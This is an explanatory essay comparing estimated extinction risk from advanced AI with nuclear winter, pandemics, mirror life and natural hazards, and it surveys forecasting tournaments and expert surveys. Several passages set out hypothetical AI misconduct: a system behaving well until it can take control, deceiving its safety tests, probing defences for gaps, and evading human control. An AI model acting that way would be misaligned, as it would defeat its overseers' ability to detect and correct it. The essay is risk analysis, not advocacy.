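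According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety of a later collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small. His published analysis was more convincing because it gave three separate reasons why a tiny black hole wouldn't destroy the Earth, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed.

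Ord and his colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't make everything look dangerous. Their example is dropping a pencil, which, without a plausible mechanism, seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it. People who argue that AI is dangerous do propose a mechanism, in which a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to take control.

The correction hardly changes a moderate estimate such as Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, but it can greatly change an estimate close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose the risk of extinction is 95 per cent if an argument is sound and 5 per cent if it is flawed, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68 per cent. The correction is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction as well as confident reassurances.

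### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Natural hazards allow a very different kind of argument, which works even for dangers that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction in any year is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

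e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of humans surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent. They conclude that the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count from the beginning of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

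This argument could have the same gap as the collider analysis, since only a species that has survived can look back at its record. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested how much this matters. If the yearly risk were very high, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly be those that did so quickly, so a long history like ours would be unusual. In the simplest model, correcting for survival less than doubles the upper limits on the risk. We could learn nothing from the record if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, but the researchers find that implausible because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere.

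The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite a warning that modern societies may be fragile in ways that make old hazards more dangerous.

The record for new technologies is far too short to be as reassuring. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from them had been 3 per cent, humanity would still have had about an 8 per cent chance of surviving this long, so the record is evidence only against risks of roughly that size or larger. AI agents that can work alone for hours are a few years old. Even with a 20 per cent yearly risk, humanity would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving two years. The safety record of weaker systems also may not apply to stronger ones.

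Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues think that people now face more danger from their own inventions than from nature. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

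### Famine after a nuclear war

The argument that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter relies on a chain of causes. Explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, the Earth cools, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, warns that uncertainty builds up along this chain. If the estimate at each of five steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the final result could be wrong by a factor of 32. The least certain parts are the fires and the responses of people and societies.

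Scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects much less soot and a milder effect. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree with RAND that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly.

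What the survivors grew would partly determine how many of them lived through the following years. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if all its foreign trade stopped. Preparations like these work because soot can't adapt to defeat them, whereas an AI system trying to kill New Zealanders might destroy their seed stores.

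Carlsmith's argument about AI is also a chain of claims, but researchers can test more of the claims in the nuclear winter argument. Without a nuclear war, they can still measure the smoke from large fires, track it through the atmosphere and grow crops in the cold. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over if it had a real chance.

### Engineered pandemics

Disease has come closer than nuclear weapons to wiping out whole populations. By one estimate, epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause human extinction by itself. It would have to reach almost everyone and be extremely lethal.

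People could also deliberately make a pathogen worse than any found in nature, and some groups have shown an interest in mass killing. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and attacked people with nerve gas.

A pathogen can evolve, but it can't plan a way onto an island that has closed its ports. People who released it deliberately might look for one, but the disease can kill them too. An AI system that released a pathogen wouldn't catch the disease, though it might still depend on people who did.

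### A warning about an organism that doesn't exist

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody ever should.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that immune systems rely on the handedness of molecules to recognise germs, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to stop mirror bacteria. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They don't say that everyone would die, and they acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain.

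Most of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were sceptical at first. Kate Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In Think Global Health, two of them wrote that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years. Their warning resembles the one about superintelligence because in both cases experts predict a disaster from something that nobody has built yet, and some of them have worked on it.

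The warning about mirror life has firmer support than the one about AI. Adamala says she could list every step that remains before somebody can build a mirror cell, whereas AI developers have no comparable list for a superintelligence. Scientists can also study how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and some experiments have already found a weak response. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing a weaker model, which is a much less reliable guide.

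The world would also lose less by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up advanced AI. Adamala and her colleagues see few benefits in making the bacteria, since chemists can produce useful mirror molecules in other ways. They want that chemistry to continue and recommend stopping only work that leads towards a living mirror organism. AI developers would find it much harder to separate safe work from dangerous work if MIRI is right that the same mechanisms make a superintelligence both useful and dangerous.

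Adamala and her colleagues don't think safeguards would be enough if someone made mirror bacteria. Laboratories have accidents, and other people could remove any weakness the designers had built into the bacteria. Once the bacteria had spread, nobody could treat every forest and field. Similar concerns apply to AI, which, unlike bacteria, might also try to escape.

### Is AI unusual because it is unreadable or because it can fight back?

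The table compares the six arguments. For AI, it assumes a system far more capable than today's.

| Danger | Known mechanism | Track record | Opponent that adapts | Safe testing | Likely survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | None before the first test | No | Partly, by measuring reactions in laboratories | None |
| Natural hazards | Yes for known ones, no for the rest | At least 200,000 years | No | Mostly through evidence of past events | Many, except after the rarest events |
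| Nuclear winter | Yes, but the amount of soot is uncertain | 81 years with nuclear weapons, no nuclear winter | People choose the targets, but soot doesn't adapt | Partly, with fires, smoke and crops | Probably billions |
| Engineered pandemic | Broadly | Natural pandemics only | Pathogens evolve, and attackers may plan | Partly, by testing defences | Probably some isolated communities |
| Mirror life | Broadly | None | It would evolve but not plan | Yes for single molecules, no for the organism | Unknown |
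| Advanced AI | The network's goals and plans may be unreadable | A few years with weaker systems | Possibly | Only on weaker systems, or on one that may recognise the test | Unknown, and dependent on its goal |

Opacity alone doesn't make AI unusual. Humanity's long survival puts an upper bound on the extinction risk from natural hazards, even ones nobody has identified, much as long use reassured people about aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. But a good record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system that might behave well until it has a chance to take control.

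An opponent that adapts can also make a small weakness far more dangerous. Suppose people depend on 100 defences, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a serious gap. A hazard that strikes one of them at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. An opponent that can inspect all 100 and choose where to attack gets through if any of them has a gap, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The opponent would have the same advantage if people could read its plans but couldn't act on them in time.

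Opacity matters here because people may not know whether they have an opponent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is looking for gaps, and it otherwise behaves like the random hazard, the chance of a breach is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 63, or about 7 per cent. If people could read the system's aims, they could refuse to run it in the bad case, which would bring the risk back to 1 per cent or less. The ability to adapt therefore makes the system more dangerous, while opacity may keep people from discovering the danger in time to avoid it.

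Hostile governments also adapt and hide their intentions, but an AI much more capable than everyone trying to restrain it would be a new kind of opponent.

### What a calculation for AI would need

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the danger of superintelligence, as physicists did for the atomic bomb. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he made such a calculation himself and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper describes as apocryphal, Compton estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before he agreed to the first atomic bomb test. The paper proposes estimating the constant from how reliably weaker AI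 systems can supervise stronger ones.

The Los Alamos report was more convincing than a single probability because it compared two physical rates. A similar argument about AI might compare a system's ability to take control with people's ability to stop it, but nobody knows how to measure either in a way that would apply to a superintelligence. Researchers could stage contests between AI systems and their supervisors and extrapolate the trend to stronger systems, but they would have to assume that the trend continued beyond the systems they had tested. The physicists had a theory that covered temperatures nobody had reached.

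It would also be hard to copy the physicists' habit of assuming the worst. This works for a weak model, which couldn't kill everyone whatever its goals were, so developers can argue that it is safe without knowing them. But if a system is capable enough to take over, assuming the worst about its goals implies a catastrophe. To argue that such a system is safe, developers would need evidence that its goals were acceptable, or that some barrier would hold even if they weren't. Because the network is opaque, they can't get the first kind of evidence by simply reading it.

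Häggström argues that developers can't get that evidence from ordinary tests either, because they can trust the results only if they already know that the model can't or won't deceive them. He calls such testing circular and, strictly speaking, useless. That judgment is too harsh for tests of models too weak to deceive anyone, but his objection becomes stronger as models improve.

Developers would also have to repeat the calculation for each new system, because each may behave differently, while nitrogen stays the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that the total risk depends on how often new systems appear as well as on the risk from each one. If each new system had a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, and a new one appeared every month, people would have a 30 per cent chance of staying in control for ten years. With one new system a year, the chance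 would be 90 per cent.

Somebody would then have to decide what risk is acceptable. Ord and his colleagues considered, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for a collider, which would allow a 1 in 8 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, because he hopes AI would protect people from other dangers. By the same calculation, that is 160 million expected deaths.

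Finally, other people would have to check the work. Ord and his colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's results. Any physicist could study nitrogen, but outsiders can study the inside of a leading AI model only if the company that owns it lets them.

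## How forecasters and experts rank the risks

Nobody can yet calculate the danger from AI as physicists did for nitrogen, so most published figures are people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected many of these judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their last changes a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts predate most of the recent advances in AI.

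### Specialists and superforecasters

The 169 participants included 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. The organisers offered money for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. They couldn't wait until 2100 to check the answers, so on distant questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

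The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which includes some outcomes in which the species might recover. The table gives each group's median forecast. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figures from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the disease figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

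| Cause (by 2100) | Catastrophe, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

A different group of specialists answered for each danger (about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for pathogens), so their columns don't show a single group's ranking. The organisers used a separate survey to ask about pathogens causing catastrophe or extinction. They kept those questions out of the debates in case the written arguments gave someone ideas for causing such an event.

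Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction estimate by their median catastrophe estimate gives 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear weapons. This is a crude measure of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, but the difference fits RAND's finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and the worry that an AI system might find and kill them.

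Hadshar sorted the teams' arguments about AI into six disputes: whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means to kill everyone, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would appear suddenly, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it power. Opacity was not one of the six, although it bears on the dispute about misalignment. Sceptics said that a system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. Others replied that several AI systems might fight over resources and kill people in the process.

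Part of the gap between the groups came from different expectations about timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or had an equally large effect on the world. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the AI specialists. So even under the same assumption, the superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than the specialists did. For extinction by 2200, the answers were closer, at 3 and 7 per cent.

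Despite their low estimates, superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6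 per cent.

This gives little reason to prefer the specialists' view of extinction. Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and the specialists were further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. Participants who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did worse.

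The results are evidence against one reason for low estimates, the expectation that AI would improve slowly, but they don't show what a much more capable system would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's estimates of extinction, because existential catastrophe is a broader category.

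### Wider questions and different wording

The best-known individual estimates from before the tournament are in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 per cent from AI, about 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. His total for all causes was one in six. In a 2024 talk revisiting the book, he was more hopeful about climate change and more worried about nuclear weapons, and he saw both good and bad developments in AI.

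Superforecasters gave much lower figures than Ord, but they agreed with him that AI was the largest danger. They disagreed with him about the order of the other risks. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

In late 2023, Katja Grace, who also helped write the black-box argument, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

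The second figure should be the lower one, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. People could also use AI to cause it deliberately. Describing a particular route probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version, which limited the first question to the next 100 years, again produced a figure of 5 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, so serious concern was common among AI researchers. But we can't tell from the survey how many of them expected everyone to die, because each question combined extinction with disempowerment.

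### The warnings of September 2026

The debate reached a far larger public after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned goals, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

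This is a personal estimate, and it is much higher than the tournament's. In 2022 the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02 per cent by 2030 and 1.1 per cent by 2050. Much has changed since then, but nobody has repeated the tournament with the same people, so it's unclear how far specialists in general have moved towards Hubinger's estimate.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board that month. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". He gave no probability that people would build it that way. Suppose the chance of that is 30 per cent, the chance of then losing control is 80 per cent, and the chance that everyone then dies is 25 per cent. The chance of extinction by this route would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25, or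 6 per cent. Someone who agrees with his warning could choose other numbers and get 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent.

Other well-known estimates are even harder to compare. Axios reports that Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague to equate with extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

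The table separates the outcomes that these estimates describe. Carlsmith's calculation would belong with the existential catastrophes.

| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% |
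| Grace's survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 10% |
| Worried group in the later debate | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the later debate | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Permanent loss of control | If people build superintelligence without better alignment | Expected, with no figure |

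In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls it irresponsible to predict confidently that AI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in his field, but he doubts that a system can keep improving itself without people. He compares the problem to making a living cell from simple chemicals, which biologists have failed to do for 70 years. His doubt is a reason to question short timescales such as Hubinger's. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's warning, which is about what would happen if people did build a superintelligence, by whatever means.

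### Opacity and misalignment in the Delphi study

None of these estimates separates the danger of opacity from the danger of bad goals. The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closer, because its experts rated lack of transparency and AI misalignment separately. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025.

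For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was within five years. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17 per cent if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9 per cent if they took practical, affordable precautions. With the same precautions, the chance of a catastrophe from lack of transparency was between 5 and 10 per cent, since every risk stayed at 5 per cent or more and only five others remained above 10. Neither misalignment nor lack of transparency was among the five most severe risks.

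So the experts didn't dismiss opacity, and they may have rated it nearly as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe if precautions were in place. But a catastrophe here could be a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or a $100 billion loss with no deaths. An unreadable system that made bad loans could cause a loss of that size without having any goals. We can learn very little from the ratings about which of the two risks is more likely to kill everyone.

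The categories also overlap. Someone who fears opacity because it would hide a misaligned system could count the resulting deaths under either heading. Participants might also give opacity a low rating because they see no danger in it by itself, yet still want developers to be able to understand how their systems work. One participant instead tied unpredictability to capability, writing that dangerous abilities emerge as developers build larger systems, which makes them "difficult to predict and control". To separate these views, researchers would have to ask experts how likely a catastrophe would be with a misaligned system that developers could understand, and with an opaque system that had no goals.

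### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody has a record of successful extinction forecasts, and nobody could build one. Even survival until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement between the tournament's two groups. Suppose someone today thinks that the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure. Survival would have a 97 per cent chance under the first and a 99.62 per cent chance under the second, so anyone alive in 2100 should believe the superforecasters with a confidence of

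0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 0.507

or 50.7 per cent, barely more than before.

The people who answer may also be unusual. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to extinction risks, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their participants also rated only risks in their own fields, which may have worried them even more. Superforecasters could have the opposite bias, since they earned their reputations on questions where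 it is usually wrong to predict dramatic change.

The wording of a question can change people's estimates of extinction risk. When the institute asked members of the public to give the risk as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or already had settled views, but nobody had tested that. AI Impacts also found that the format of its public poll changed the answers.

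Four months of debate, which might have corrected some of these errors, changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were carefully weighing evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants blamed the format. One said that no conversation in a comment thread had ever changed his mind, and that he had wanted to arrange calls.

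Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments into separate claims, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ on how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be what persuaded them. Still, the finding may explain why exchanging probabilities changed so few minds, since two people can put the risk at 1 per cent and 50 per cent without saying which of those claims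 they disagree about.
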